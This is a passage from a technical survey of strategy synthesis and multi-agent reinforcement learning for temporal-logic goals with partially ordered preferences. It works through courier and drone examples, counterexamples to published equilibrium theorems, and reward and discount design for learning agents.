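The guarantee also depends on Kulkarni and colleagues' rule that a strategy must stop on every possible play. A courier that must eventually give up on door 1 may deliver nothing, so its worst rank is 2, the same as if it had never left the depot. To guarantee rank 1, it must be allowed to keep trying, even if an endless play is possible, as long as that play has probability zero.

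### Adding admissibility

Admissibility alone would be a poor replacement for the guarantee. In the safe-or-risky game, both choices are admissible because each does better than the other against some opponent. An agent that accepted any admissible strategy could therefore choose "risky" and end up with c, even though it could have guaranteed b.

It is more useful as a second requirement, applied to the strategies that achieve the best guaranteed rank. The courier game shows what this can add. Consider a courier that follows these rules:

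- With nothing delivered, it goes to door 2 if the interceptor is at least two steps from the door, and otherwise to door 1.
- After delivering parcel 2, it tries to leave while the interceptor is at least two steps away, and stops if the interceptor is closer.
- Once back at the depot with parcel 2 delivered, it keeps trying to reach door 1.
- It stops when it reaches door 1.

The interceptor can never capture this courier, because the courier still has time to stop after a single failed move. The courier delivers at least one parcel with probability one, so it keeps the rank-1 guarantee. Against an interceptor that hurries, the courier has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of reaching door 2 and leaving again without a failed move, in which case it delivers both parcels. It delivers only parcel 2 with probability 0.32 and only parcel 1 with probability 0.04. Against an interceptor that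 never moves, it delivers both parcels with probability one.

The algorithm's strategy, which stops at the first delivery, never does better than rank 1. The rules above do at least as well against every interceptor and strictly better against one that never moves. So the algorithm can return a strategy that is dominated in the ordinary sense, and the second requirement would exclude it.

Replacing a dominated strategy with one that dominates it keeps the guarantee, since the new strategy does at least as well against every opponent. This does not show that repeated replacement always ends in an undominated strategy. Basset and colleagues prove that undominated, or admissible, strategies always exist when players move simultaneously and may randomise. Their proof covers goals that a player either meets or misses, in games where the only randomness comes from the players. Extending it to preferences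 with several ranks and to moves that can fail would need a further proof.

They also show that the definition of winning can change which of two strategies is better. In their example, the agent needs the opponent's cooperation to reach the last stage, where each chooses between two options every round and the agent wins once their choices match. An agent that tosses a coin each round will eventually match with probability one, so under the almost-sure criterion it dominates an agent that always picks the first option. If winning means success on every possible play, the coin-tosser never wins, because an endless run of mismatches is possible. The agent with the fixed choice still wins against an opponent who picks the matching option, so it is the better of the two under this definition. An engineer who adds admissibility to the courier's planner would have to use the almost-sure version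 to match the guarantee from the loop.

### Outcomes that nobody compared

Suppose the principal prefers a to b and b to c, and has never compared d with any of them. Since nothing is strictly better than d, it has rank 0, the same as a. If the agent can guarantee either a or d, the algorithm has no reason to choose a. If it can guarantee only b or d, the algorithm chooses d, because d's rank of 0 is lower than b's rank of 1. But the principal never said that d was better than b. They may have forgotten about d, which could be as bad as the courier leaving both parcels in the street.

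Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) observe that methods based on a total order do not apply when some outcomes are not ranked against each other. Giving each outcome a whole-number rank restores a total order, because any two whole numbers can be compared. An outcome's rank is the length of the longest chain of strictly better outcomes, so an outcome gets the best rank unless the principal has said that another is better.

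This explains why the drone experiment needs the extra assumption that any delivery is better than none. The four comparisons do not include the outcome "no deliveries". Without the assumption, that outcome would be incomparable with every other outcome and have rank 0. The loop would succeed at k = 0, before the drone had moved, because the starting state would already be a target. Every valid starting cell would get the value 0, including those from which the drone can deliver nothing. A drone that made the forbidden fact o true would also end at rank 0, because it would satisfy none of the four formulas.

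The assumption is reasonable for parcels, and a principal would probably accept it at once. But someone has to add it as a preference. If it is missing, the algorithm gives no warning and returns a result that looks like a perfect score.

Ranks can also depend on how finely the principal describes each goal. Suppose they prefer medicine within one hour to medicine within two, and within two to within three. They also prefer court papers today to tomorrow, but do not compare medicine with papers. Medicine within three hours then has rank 2, and papers tomorrow has rank 1. An agent that can guarantee only one of these will deliver the papers. If the principal had not distinguished between one hour and two, both would have rank 1 and the agent could choose either. The 2024 paper acknowledges that incomparable states can have different ranks, but the loop still uses the difference to choose between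 them.

A simple check is to show the principal every outcome with rank 0 and ask whether each is really among the best. A program can also layer the outcomes from the bottom up, by repeatedly removing every outcome that has no remaining outcome worse than it. In the example with a, b, c and d, outcome d is in the best layer counting from the top and in the worst counting from the bottom. A mismatch like this shows that gaps in the ranking determine where the outcome falls, rather than anything the principal said. The courier's five outcomes fall in the same layers either way.

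Another remedy is to replace ranks as targets with the increasing sets of outcomes that the strong order uses to compare lotteries, and run the same almost-sure test on each set. In the example, the agent would find two separate guarantees, "b or better" and "d", and the principal could choose between them. This takes more runs, because n mutually incomparable outcomes have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty increasing sets but only one rank.

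The courier's ranking has six such sets, so the extra computation is small, and the result is more informative. The courier can guarantee "both parcels or only parcel 1", but not "both parcels or only parcel 2". Rank 1 doesn't capture this difference because it means only that some parcel will arrive. If parcel 1 holds the medicine, the principal may well prefer guaranteeing its delivery to using the more ambitious strategy, which against a hurrying interceptor delivers both parcels 64% of the time but fails to deliver the medicine 32% of the time.

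## Equilibrium guarantees when both players have incomplete preferences

In the safe-or-risky game, an agent that knows nothing about the opponent should take the certain outcome b. If it knows that the opponent also prefers a to c, it should take the risky option and let the opponent choose between a and c, which yields a. A worst-case guarantee does not take this knowledge into account.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by deviating alone. When preferences are incomplete, a player gains only by reaching a strictly better outcome, not an incomparable one.

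An equilibrium can give the agent more than it could guarantee, but it offers less protection. If the principal is wrong about what the opponent wants, or the opponent blunders, the agent that took the risk ends up with c. Planning for a rational opponent therefore makes sense when the principal has good evidence about the opponent's preferences and can tolerate being wrong. For example, a company that operates both drones has such evidence.

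### Shared and partly shared preferences

Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) worked out equilibria for deterministic, turn-based games. They first consider players with identical preferences and prove that two strategies form an equilibrium exactly when they lead to a maximal reachable outcome. A reachable outcome is maximal if the players prefer no other reachable outcome to it.

Half of this is right. If the players reach such an outcome, neither can gain by deviating, and both parts of the published proof argue only for this half. But the players can also be in equilibrium at a worse outcome. Suppose both players in the safe-or-risky game prefer a to b and b to c, the agent plays safe, and the opponent plans to pick c if it gets the choice. The agent would lose by taking the risk, and the opponent can't gain by changing a plan it never carries out. They are in equilibrium at b, although both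 prefer a.

In the drone example for this case, two drones can swap packages when they are close together. They have ten time steps, and both most want to deliver package 1 and at least one other. Drone A starts at cell (0, 0), and they can achieve this if drone B starts at one of four cells, such as (2, 3). In one equilibrium, A fetches package 1 while B fetches package 3, they swap, and each delivers the package it received, which takes nine steps. In a second equilibrium from the same cells, they swap packages 1 and 2 at a different place, which takes ten steps. Each drone therefore has to know which plan the other is following.

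When preferences overlap only partly, the key factor is whether a player "needs cooperation", meaning it could reach a better rank with the other's help than it can guarantee alone. In one example, A most wants package 1 delivered first, while B most wants package 2 delivered first and package 1 after it. Starting from (2, 3), B cannot deliver anything in time by itself, but A can guarantee delivering package 1 first. If A ignores B's preferences, B gets rank 2. If A is willing to help without worsening its own outcome, it takes package 2 from B on the way and delivers it after package 1, which gives B rank 1.

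The results are less reliable when both players need help. Kulkarni and colleagues say that if both have a reason to cooperate, the equilibria are exactly the Pareto outcomes, but this is false under the usual meaning of "Pareto". Suppose player 1 can keep a parcel or hand it to player 2, who then either shares the delivery fee or keeps it all. Sharing is Pareto optimal, and both players prefer it to no handover. But it is not an equilibrium, because player 2 does better by keeping the whole fee.

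The paper's formal definition is stricter and requires an outcome with the lowest rank for both players at once. The paper's own drone example does not meet this requirement. When B starts at (2, 1), the drones deliver package 2 and then package 1, which is B's favourite outcome but only A's second choice.

### Opposed preferences and ranks that don't add up

If the players have opposite and complete preferences, worst-case planning and equilibrium coincide in these games. Let k be the lowest rank that the agent can guarantee. The opponent can prevent the agent from doing better than k, so when both players use their best worst-case strategies, the agent gets exactly k and neither player can improve by changing only their own strategy.

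Kulkarni and colleagues extend this argument to incomplete preferences by claiming that the two players' ranks for an outcome always add up to the same number. If that were true, a lower rank for one player would always mean a higher rank for the other. The 2025 paper on games with chance repeats the claim as a lemma. A ranking with one uncompared outcome refutes it. The agent prefers a to b and b to c, the opponent has the reverse preferences, and neither compares d with anything:

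| Outcome | Agent's rank | Opponent's rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proof assumes that an outcome must have the highest rank if nothing is worse than it. Nothing is worse than d, but d has rank 0 for both players because nothing is better than it either.

The equilibrium result fails too, as an example with a slightly larger ranking shows. The principal prefers medicine within one hour to medicine within two, and within two to within three. The principal also prefers court papers delivered today to papers delivered tomorrow, but doesn't compare medicine with papers. The opponent has the reverse preferences. It moves first and either lets the medicine through in two hours or leaves the agent with the papers, which the agent can deliver today or tomorrow.

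Medicine in two hours and papers tomorrow both have rank 1 for the agent. The opponent may choose the medicine, so the agent's worst rank is 1 whatever it plans to do with the papers, and "deliver them tomorrow" counts as a best worst-case strategy. The opponent's worst rank is also 1 for both of its moves, so leaving the papers counts as well. Under these two strategies, the agent delivers the papers tomorrow but would gain by delivering them today. The strategies are therefore not an equilibrium, even though this game has neither chance nor simultaneous moves.

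The claim does hold for some incomplete rankings, including the courier's. For each of the courier's five outcomes, the two ranks add up to 3, because the outcomes fall into the same layers whether counted from the top or from the bottom.

In the drone experiment for opposed preferences, when A starts at (0, 0), B can block every delivery by starting at (0, 1), (0, 3) or (1, 2). The 2025 paper gives the same three cells as A's bad starting cells, which is odd because moves in that game are noisy and simultaneous. Neither paper explains the match, which is one more reason not to rely on the 2025 figures.

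### Testing the theorem for games with chance

Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) claim that any two non-dominated almost-sure winning strategies, one for each player, form a risk-averse Nash equilibrium, in which each player judges a pair of strategies by the worst outcome that has a positive probability. Whether the theorem is true depends on how one reads "non-dominated".

The theorem is almost trivial under the printed definition, because a strategy that is unbeaten by any alternative against every opponent strategy is also unbeaten against the one the opponent actually plays. But some games, such as the safe-or-risky game, have no such strategy, so the theorem does not apply to them.

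If "non-dominated" instead means having the best worst case, as in the 2024 paper, the theorem is false, as matching pennies shows. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails. The agent wins if the choices match, and the opponent wins if they differ. The worst case of every strategy is losing, so the algorithm may return "heads" for both players. The agent then wins, and the opponent would gain by switching to tails.

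In matching pennies, the problem comes from simultaneous moves rather than the lemma, since the ranks do add up to a constant. There is a risk-averse equilibrium in which both players toss a coin, but the rank method does not select it over "heads". The difference would matter to a principal, because an agent that always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, while one that tosses a coin wins half the time.

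Chance can cause the same failure when the players take turns. Suppose the agent prefers a to b and b to c, and the opponent has the reverse preferences. The opponent moves first and either gambles, which leads to a or c with equal probability, or lets the agent choose between a and b. The agent's worst rank is 2 whatever it plans, because the opponent may gamble and c may come up. The opponent's worst rank is also 2 for both moves, because each can lead to a. Every strategy therefore passes the test, including the pair in which the opponent lets the agent choose and the agent picks b, even though the agent would gain by picking a.

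The opponent's gamble is also a counterexample to the paper's next lemma, which extends the constant-sum property from single outcomes to worst cases. Under the gamble, the worst possible outcome is c for the agent and a for the opponent, so their worst-case ranks add up to 4 instead of 2. Two risk-averse players are therefore not in pure conflict when chance can produce a bad outcome for either of them.

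These counterexamples remove the assurance that the opponent has no reason to change its behavior. The agent is still guaranteed to reach rank k or better with probability one, because the proof of that guarantee does not use the theorem. An engineer can still test a particular pair of strategies by fixing one player's strategy and checking whether the other player can secure a better worst outcome, which is a single-agent planning problem.

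### Finding an equilibrium with private preferences

Probine, Kulkarni and Topcu (2025), in *Privacy-aware Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered LTLf Objectives*, give a method for turn-based games without chance that compares outcomes directly and needs no ranks. It also lets the players keep their preferences to themselves. Both know the list of formulas, but each knows only its own ranking of them. For each state w in which the play might end, the algorithm does the following:

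1. It asks each player for the states from which that player could force an ending it strictly prefers to w. Each player works this out privately and reports only the set of states.
2. It looks for a path from the start to w that avoids both sets.
3. If there is one, both players agree to follow it. If a player leaves the path, the other switches to a punishment strategy, which prevents any ending that the deviating player prefers to w.

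The agreed path and the punishments form an equilibrium. If no w works, no equilibrium exists. The running time is at most proportional to m × n^(7/3), where n is the number of states in the product game and m is the number of possible moves between them.

The answers often reveal only part of the preferences. Probine and colleagues took a game with four possible endings and compared the answers that each possible ranking of them would produce. Most rankings gave the same sets of states as at least three others. Even with the information revealed by the punishment strategies, most rankings remained indistinguishable from at least one other. This is weaker than a formal privacy guarantee, which the researchers leave for future work. The algorithm also relies on truthful answers, which a hostile interceptor would have little reason to give.

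The same paper has a small game with no equilibrium. Two players take turns, and each can end the game on its own turn but wants the other to end it. Each player can make the play visit its favourite state, but neither can make it end there. If every strategy has to stop eventually, each player can outwait the other, so one of them always has a reason to change strategy. This contradicts the 2024 paper, which also requires strategies to stop and claims that an equilibrium always exists.

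Allowing endless play solves the problem. Bruyère and Raskin prove that an equilibrium always exists in turn-based games on infinite plays if each player's preferences form a preorder with finitely many classes of equally good plays. In the waiting game, if "never ends" is the worst outcome for both players, one can refuse ever to stop, and the other then does best to end the game at once. A principal who lets an agent wait should therefore include "never ends" in the ranking.

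The proof extends each incomplete ranking to a complete one that keeps every strict preference and every tie, then finds an equilibrium for the complete rankings. This is also an equilibrium for the original preferences, because any gain under the original ranking would be a gain under the extended one. Different extensions can lead to different equilibria, so the choice of extension still matters to the principal.

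### What a player can guarantee without ranks

Preference automata that read two plays at once can describe rankings with infinitely many classes, for which whole-number ranks and the existence proof no longer work. Bruyère and colleagues study such preferences in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, again for turn-based games without chance. They define the value of a game for a player as the set of plays for which the player has a strategy that guarantees a result at least as good.

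In one example, a player at a fork can visit target 1 or target 2 but not both, and doesn't compare the two. The value contains every play that visits at most one target, because for each of these the player can choose the branch that matches it. No single strategy matches all of them, so the player has no optimal strategy. The value shows that the player can choose which target to reach, while a rank would show only that it can reach one.

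Optimal strategies can also fail to exist when the preferences are complete. If a player wants to reach a target, but as late as possible, then for every strategy there is a better one that waits a step longer. Bruyère and Raskin use this preference to show that even a one-player game may have no equilibrium.

A program can still answer most questions about these games. In the table, a "given play" ends in a loop that repeats forever, and given strategies have finite memory.

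| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can a player guarantee to match or beat a given play? | equivalent to solving a parity game |
| Is a given play the result of some equilibrium? | equivalent to solving a parity game |
| Do given strategies form an equilibrium? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does any equilibrium exist? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does an equilibrium exist whose result satisfies a given temporal-logic formula? | PSPACE-complete |

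In a parity game, one player tries to make the play satisfy the acceptance condition of a parity automaton. The existence result improves on Bruyère and Raskin's algorithm, which took time doubly exponential in the number of players. As in the private-preferences algorithm, a play results from an equilibrium exactly when, for each player, the others can follow the play and punish that player for deviating from it.

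### Announcing a strategy first

When an agent's rules are public, or an opponent has watched the agent long enough to predict it, the agent acts as a leader that commits to a strategy. The other players respond with an equilibrium among themselves, and a single opponent plays a best response. Finding a good strategy to commit to is called rational synthesis.

In the cooperative version, the agent succeeds if at least one equilibrium response leads to an acceptable result. Bruyère and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a strategy exists is PSPACE-complete. In the non-cooperative version, every equilibrium response must lead to an acceptable result. A cautious principal would want this guarantee, but deciding whether any strategy provides it is undecidable even with one opponent, so no algorithm can answer the question for every game.

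The proof uses a variant of a classic undecidable problem, which is to decide, given a list of word pairs, whether there is an infinite sequence of pairs whose first words, joined in order, spell the same text as their second words. The leader's strategy encodes a proposed solution. If the solution is correct, the opponent prefers some other response to each response available, and so has no best response. The proof also gives the leader a requirement that no play satisfies, so the leader can succeed only if there are no equilibrium responses.

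A principal's guarantee could be vacuous in the same way. "Every equilibrium response is acceptable" is true when no equilibrium response exists, so one should check separately that at least one does.

Checking a given finite-memory strategy is PSPACE-complete in both versions. An engineer can therefore propose strategies and test them, even though no program can always determine whether a good one exists. Bruyère and colleagues suggest that the non-cooperative problem may become decidable for preferences that an automaton can evaluate one play at a time. Preference automata produce rankings of this kind, but nobody has yet proved that the problem is decidable for them.

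### Threats that nobody would carry out

Some equilibria depend on a threat that would hurt the player who carried it out. In another example from Probine and colleagues, a drone and a truck pass a package between them, and both prefer any of four delivery points to everywhere else. In one equilibrium, the truck delivers to the drone's favourite point because the drone threatens to abandon the package elsewhere if the truck passes it back. Carrying out the threat would leave the drone worse off than cooperating again. The bad equilibrium in the safe-or-risky game is similar, since the opponent plans to pick c although it prefers a.

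A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the strategies to be in equilibrium after every history, including those the players never expect to see. In the safe-or-risky game with shared preferences, the opponent must then plan to pick *a*, and the agent takes the risk.

Such an equilibrium need not exist if the players don't randomise. In an example that Bruyère and colleagues take from earlier work, two players alternate, and each can end the game on its turn, player 1 with outcome c and player 2 with outcome d. Player 1 likes d best, then c, then endless play. Player 2 likes endless play best, then d, then c.

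If player 2 is going to stop, player 1 waits for d. But if player 1 always waits, player 2 prefers to go on forever. Player 1 then does better to stop, and player 2, expecting this, wants to stop first. So no pair of strategies is an equilibrium from every point in the game, even though both players have complete preferences over just three outcomes.

In September 2026, Bruyère and colleagues proved that deciding whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player at least a stated outcome is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. This holds even with two players or with three outcomes per player. They allow any preferences over finitely many outcomes, with a separate automaton to recognise each outcome. For Nash equilibria, the problem is also EXPTIME-complete in general, but it is PSPACE-complete when the number of outcomes is fixed.

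Bruyère and colleagues use an algorithm that turns the question of whether an equilibrium exists into a game between a Prover and a Challenger. The Prover proposes an equilibrium move by move and announces what each player will get. The Challenger can make any player deviate, and the Prover must then announce a new result that the deviating player does not prefer to the old one. The Prover can win exactly when an equilibrium exists. Bruyère and colleagues conjecture that the problem is undecidable for preferences that require reading two plays at once.

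### Adding chance

The methods that don't use ranks assume that each pair of strategies produces a single play. In a stochastic game, a pair produces a lottery over plays, which makes deviations harder to punish. For example, an interceptor that sees only positions can't tell whether a courier still at the depot stayed on purpose or tried to leave and failed.

Filling the gaps in the preferences also works when both players have incomplete preferences, at least when play lasts a fixed number of rounds. One can assign numbers to each player's outcomes that respect its ranking, so that a strictly better outcome always has a higher number. John Nash's 1950 theorem then ensures that the game has an equilibrium in randomised strategies. At this equilibrium, neither player can switch to a lottery that is better under the strong stochastic order, because such a lottery would have a higher expected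 number. Kulkarni and colleagues trace this way of completing preferences to the economist Sophie Bade's work on one-shot games.

Choosing the numbers, like choosing the weights for the robot bee, settles comparisons that the principal's ranking left open. In matching pennies the ranking leaves nothing open, and the method finds the coin-toss equilibrium that the rank-based algorithm can miss.

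## Learning a strategy when the dynamics are unknown

To use the rank method, an engineer must know which states can follow each pair of moves. Methods that compute satisfaction probabilities also require the probability of each of those states. An engineer who sends a courier into an unfamiliar town may know neither. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead plays the game many times, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its strategy to increase a reward, so the principal's formula has to be translated into a reward.

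### Paying for an accepted trace

In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) use what they call a reward automaton. The automaton for the formula runs in parallel with the game. When the play ends, the agent receives 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. A strategy that satisfies the formula with probability p therefore has expected reward p, so maximising the expected reward maximises the satisfaction probability.

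With the goal F d1 ∧ G ¬c, the courier receives a reward of 1 if the play ends in the state "done". Rewarding it when it first reaches "done" would be wrong because it might go on to door 2, where the interceptor could still capture it. The agent also has to observe the automaton's state and, if plays have a time limit, the number of steps left.

The agent can learn without knowing the transition probabilities, but it still needs a labelling function. If a sensor reports d1 when the courier has only reached the garden gate, training will favour strategies that stop at the gate.

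This reward is defined for a single formula rather than a ranking. An engineer could combine it with the ranks by giving a reward of 1 for every ending of rank k or better. The agent would then learn to maximise the probability of such an ending, but would have no reason to prefer an ending of rank 0 to one of rank k.

### How discounting changes the goal

Many learning algorithms multiply a reward by a discount γ, a number slightly below 1, for every step before it arrives. If all plays last exactly H steps, every reward shrinks by the same factor γᴴ and the best strategy stays the same. If a play stops as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, early successes count for more than late ones. Here are two strategies under a discount of 0.99:

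| Strategy | Probability of success | Step at which it succeeds | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.80 | 5 | 0.80 × 0.99⁵ = 0.76 |
| Slow | 0.90 | 50 | 0.90 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.54 |

Training favours the quick strategy, although it fails twice as often. A principal who wrote "eventually" never asked for speed.

Adalat and colleagues prove that the discounted reward falls short of the satisfaction probability by at most 1 − γᴴ, where H is now the maximum number of steps. To keep the shortfall below a chosen ξ, it is enough to set

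γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

With such a discount, training ranks two strategies correctly whenever their success probabilities differ by more than ξ. For H = 50 and ξ = 0.1, the discount must be at least 0.9979. At 0.998, the slow strategy correctly scores higher than the quick one, 0.81 to 0.79. The researchers' pursuit tasks last up to 100 steps and use a discount of 0.99, so the shortfall there could reach 0.63.

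Setting γ to 1 removes the bias and is safe when plays have a time limit. Without a limit, the agent may put off the goal forever. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the agent can move to either state at every step and wants to reach state 1. Since it can always go there later, staying in state 0 has the same value as moving, so an agent that picks any move with the highest value may never leave. The courier that waited at the depot to keep out of the rain had the same problem. The paper's solution is to add a countdown to the state and start it at the shortest time in which the agent can still achieve the best result, so that needless waiting leaves too little time to achieve it.

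### Goals that never finish

Some goals have no final step at which to give a reward. For example, a patrol robot might have to return home infinitely often and enter a danger zone only finitely often. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a learning method for such goals in turn-based games. The method looks for the strategy most likely to satisfy the goal against the worst possible opponent.

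The method translates the LTL formula into a parity automaton, whose priorities are called colours. Every state of the product game gets a colour, and the convention here is that the largest colour that recurs forever must be odd instead of even. For the patrol robot, the danger zone can have colour 2, home colour 1 and everywhere else colour 0.

The colours determine both the rewards and the discounts. Let κ be the number of colours and ε a small positive number. A state with colour c has discount 1 − ε^(κ−c). It pays ε^(κ−c) if c is odd and nothing if c is even. With ε = 0.1, the patrol robot faces these numbers:

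| Place | Colour | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger zone | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Home | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |

Suppose the robot starts at home and alternates forever between home and a harmless place. With ε = 0.1, its total reward v satisfies v = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.999 × v, so v is about 0.91. If it alternates between home and the danger zone instead, v = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 × v, so v is about 0.09. With ε = 0.01, the totals are about 0.99 and 0.01. As ε approaches 0, the total approaches 1 for the acceptable patrol and 0 for the unacceptable one. Each visit to the danger zone multiplies later rewards by 1 − ε, so a finite number of visits has little effect on the total when ε is small.

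Bozkurt and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For any fixed pair of strategies that depend only on the product state and do not randomise, the expected total reward approaches the satisfaction probability as ε tends to zero. There are finitely many such strategies, so when ε is small enough, the best strategy for the reward is also the best for the worst-case probability. The standard minimax-Q algorithm then converges to this strategy. Minimax-Q estimates the value of each state from experience, using the best move where the agent chooses and the most damaging one where the opponent chooses.

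The proof shows that a small enough ε exists but doesn't give a value that an engineer could use in an unknown game. Choosing a tiny ε to be safe makes learning very slow. With seven colours and ε = 0.01, for example, colour 0 has a discount of 1 − 10⁻¹⁴. The researchers therefore start with a single colour and add higher ones only if the play keeps visiting them.

The experiments used simulated robots crossing small grids while an opponent tried to push them sideways. The learner did not know the model of each grid, but the researchers did, so they could compute the strongest opponent and test each learned strategy against it. On a larger grid, where no strategy could guarantee meeting the specification with probability above 0.9, the version that adds colours gradually came close to 0.9 from the hardest starting cell. The basic version reached about 0.5, and an earlier method by other researchers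 learned nothing useful. For a simulated robot arm, the researchers could not compute the strongest opponent and wrote one by hand, so those results are weaker evidence of worst-case performance.

### What a finite number of plays can guarantee

Minimax-Q finds the best strategy in the limit, but training has to stop. A principal would like a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that after a known number of plays, the learned strategy is very likely to be close to the best one. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL goal allows such a guarantee in every environment if and only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the goal is true.

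In their example, an agent with no opponent has two moves. One leads to the goal with a small probability p, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Repeating the first move reaches the goal with probability one and repeating the second never reaches it, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In N attempts, it sees either move take effect with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a billion, the agent sees a move take effect in a million attempts only about 0.1% of the time, and otherwise it has to guess. For any number of attempts, p can be small enough that the agent will probably have to guess.

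A time limit removes the difficulty. If the agent has only 100 steps, even the right move reaches the goal with a probability of about one in ten million, so guessing wrong lowers the probability of success by at most about that amount. A PAC guarantee is therefore possible for the goal "deliver parcel 1 within 100 steps" but not for "keep trying until parcel 1 arrives".

Rare events can also undermine the rank method if an engineer fills in the model from observed plays. If a move leads to capture once in a billion attempts, the model would probably omit that outcome. The algorithm might then wrongly report that the courier avoids capture with probability one.

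More information about the environment can make the guarantee possible. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives an algorithm for agents that face chance but no opponent, and notes that the number of samples such goals require depends on some knowledge of the transition probabilities. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) covers turn-based games in which one player wants to reach a target. It uses the "expected conditional distance", which measures how many steps it takes on average to reach the target. If both players know this distance, they can learn near-optimal strategies from a number of samples polynomial in the distance and the size of the game, even if each player uses its own algorithm and sees only the states where it moves.

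### Continuous movement

Real drones move through continuous space, so an agent can't keep a table of states. *STLGame* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) expresses the task in signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and time limits to LTL. Each formula has a "robustness", a number that measures by how much a play satisfies or violates it, with negative values indicating a violation. For example, the robustness of "always stay at least 2 metres from the other drone" can be the smallest distance in metres between the drones during the play, minus 2. "And" takes the minimum of two robustness values, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time.

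One player maximises the expected robustness and the other minimises it. Training uses fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the other's past strategies. The method computes how the robustness changes with each move and uses this gradient to improve a neural network. With the same amount of simulation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained only on the final score failed to converge.

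To see how much the choice of training opponent matters, they collected strong opponent strategies and used only some of them for training. They then compared the equilibrium strategy from fictitious play with a best response to the average of the opponents in the training set. The table gives the share of plays that satisfied the formula:

| Task | Strategy | Opponents in the training set | New opponents |
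|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Equilibrium | 94.7% | 88.0% |
| Drones | Best response | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| Vehicles | Equilibrium | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Vehicles | Best response | 20.0% | 2.0% |

The best response did slightly better against the opponents it had trained on and very badly against the others. The low rates for vehicles also show that an equilibrium strategy can fail most of the time, though it may still be the best one available in a game that favours the opponent.

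Maximizing expected robustness can also favor a different strategy from maximizing the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose one strategy has a robustness of 1 in half of all plays and −0.2 in the other half, while another always has 0.1. The first has the higher average, 0.4, but violates the formula half the time, while the second always satisfies it. A principal who cares only whether the drone keeps its distance would prefer the second.

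### One probabilistic goal for each agent

Adalat and colleagues drop the assumption that the players want opposite things. Each agent has its own LTLf goal with a threshold, such as "reach the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.75", and its payoff is the probability that it satisfies its goal. They use training to search for strategies from which no agent can gain more than 0.05 by deviating alone. After training, they estimate the satisfaction probabilities and any gains from deviating from further plays.

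They prove convergence for one of their learning algorithms, tabular Nash-Q. It keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a product state, a time step and a joint move. Each entry estimates the payoffs that will follow for all the agents. To update an entry, the algorithm looks at the next state, treats the estimates there as a one-shot game, finds a Nash equilibrium of that game and uses its payoffs. In a game with a time limit, the learned strategies approach an equilibrium under these conditions:

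- All initial estimates lie between 0 and 1.
- The algorithm keeps updating every joint move in every reachable state. The step sizes for each entry add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this requirement.
- The next states come from the game's true transition probabilities, and the rule for choosing an equilibrium satisfies a mild technical condition.
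- Small errors in the estimates cause only small changes in the payoffs of the equilibrium that the algorithm selects.

The last condition can fail when a game has several equilibria. Suppose two drones meet at a narrow passage. Whichever goes first will succeed with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, and either order is an equilibrium. Both orders have the same total payoff, so a tiny estimation error can change which one is selected. Each drone's estimated payoff then jumps between 0.9 and 0.6, and the estimates for earlier states may never converge.

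Rewarding the agent only at the end also makes successes rare early in training. The researchers address this by replaying recorded plays as if the automaton had started in a different state. Suppose the courier must deliver both parcels but delivers only parcel 1 in one play, so its real reward is 0. The program replays the same movements as if parcel 2 had already arrived, so the automaton accepts and the reward is 1. The courier thus learns what to do once parcel 2 is delivered, although it has never delivered that parcel. This works because the courier's movements follow the same physics whatever the automaton has recorded. The opponent's recorded moves may fit less well, since an interceptor might have behaved differently if parcel 2 had really arrived.

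### What the agents learned

The eight tasks come from five kinds of game:

- In four pursuit tasks, a guard faces one or two intruders on a slippery grid. In the "classic" version, the intruders try to reach a goal without colliding. In the "capture" version, they try to avoid the guard.
- In Coins, each of two players must collect a coin of its own colour before one of the other colour.
- In Stag Hunt, two players repeatedly choose Stag or Hare and have to coordinate.
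- In Commons Harvest, each of four players must collect an apple without another player zapping it.
- In Territory, each of two players tries to be the first to claim a resource alone.

The researchers trained every algorithm five times on each task, with different random seeds, and tested each result on 1,000 new plays. Nash-Q, the only algorithm with a convergence proof, finished on Stag Hunt but ran out of time after 96 hours on the other tasks. The remaining results come from neural-network methods that have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium.

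For each task, the researchers selected the algorithm whose most successful agent had the highest satisfaction rate. That agent's rate was above 0.9 on six of the eight tasks. The other agents often did much worse. The table gives average satisfaction rates, with thresholds in brackets:

| Task | Agents that met their threshold | Agents that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Classic pursuit, one intruder | guard 0.979 (0.1) | intruder 0.020 (0.75) |
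| Capture, one intruder | intruder 1.000 (0.5) | guard 0.000 (0.3) |
| Classic pursuit, two intruders | both intruders 0.975 (0.1) | guard 0.011 (0.5) |
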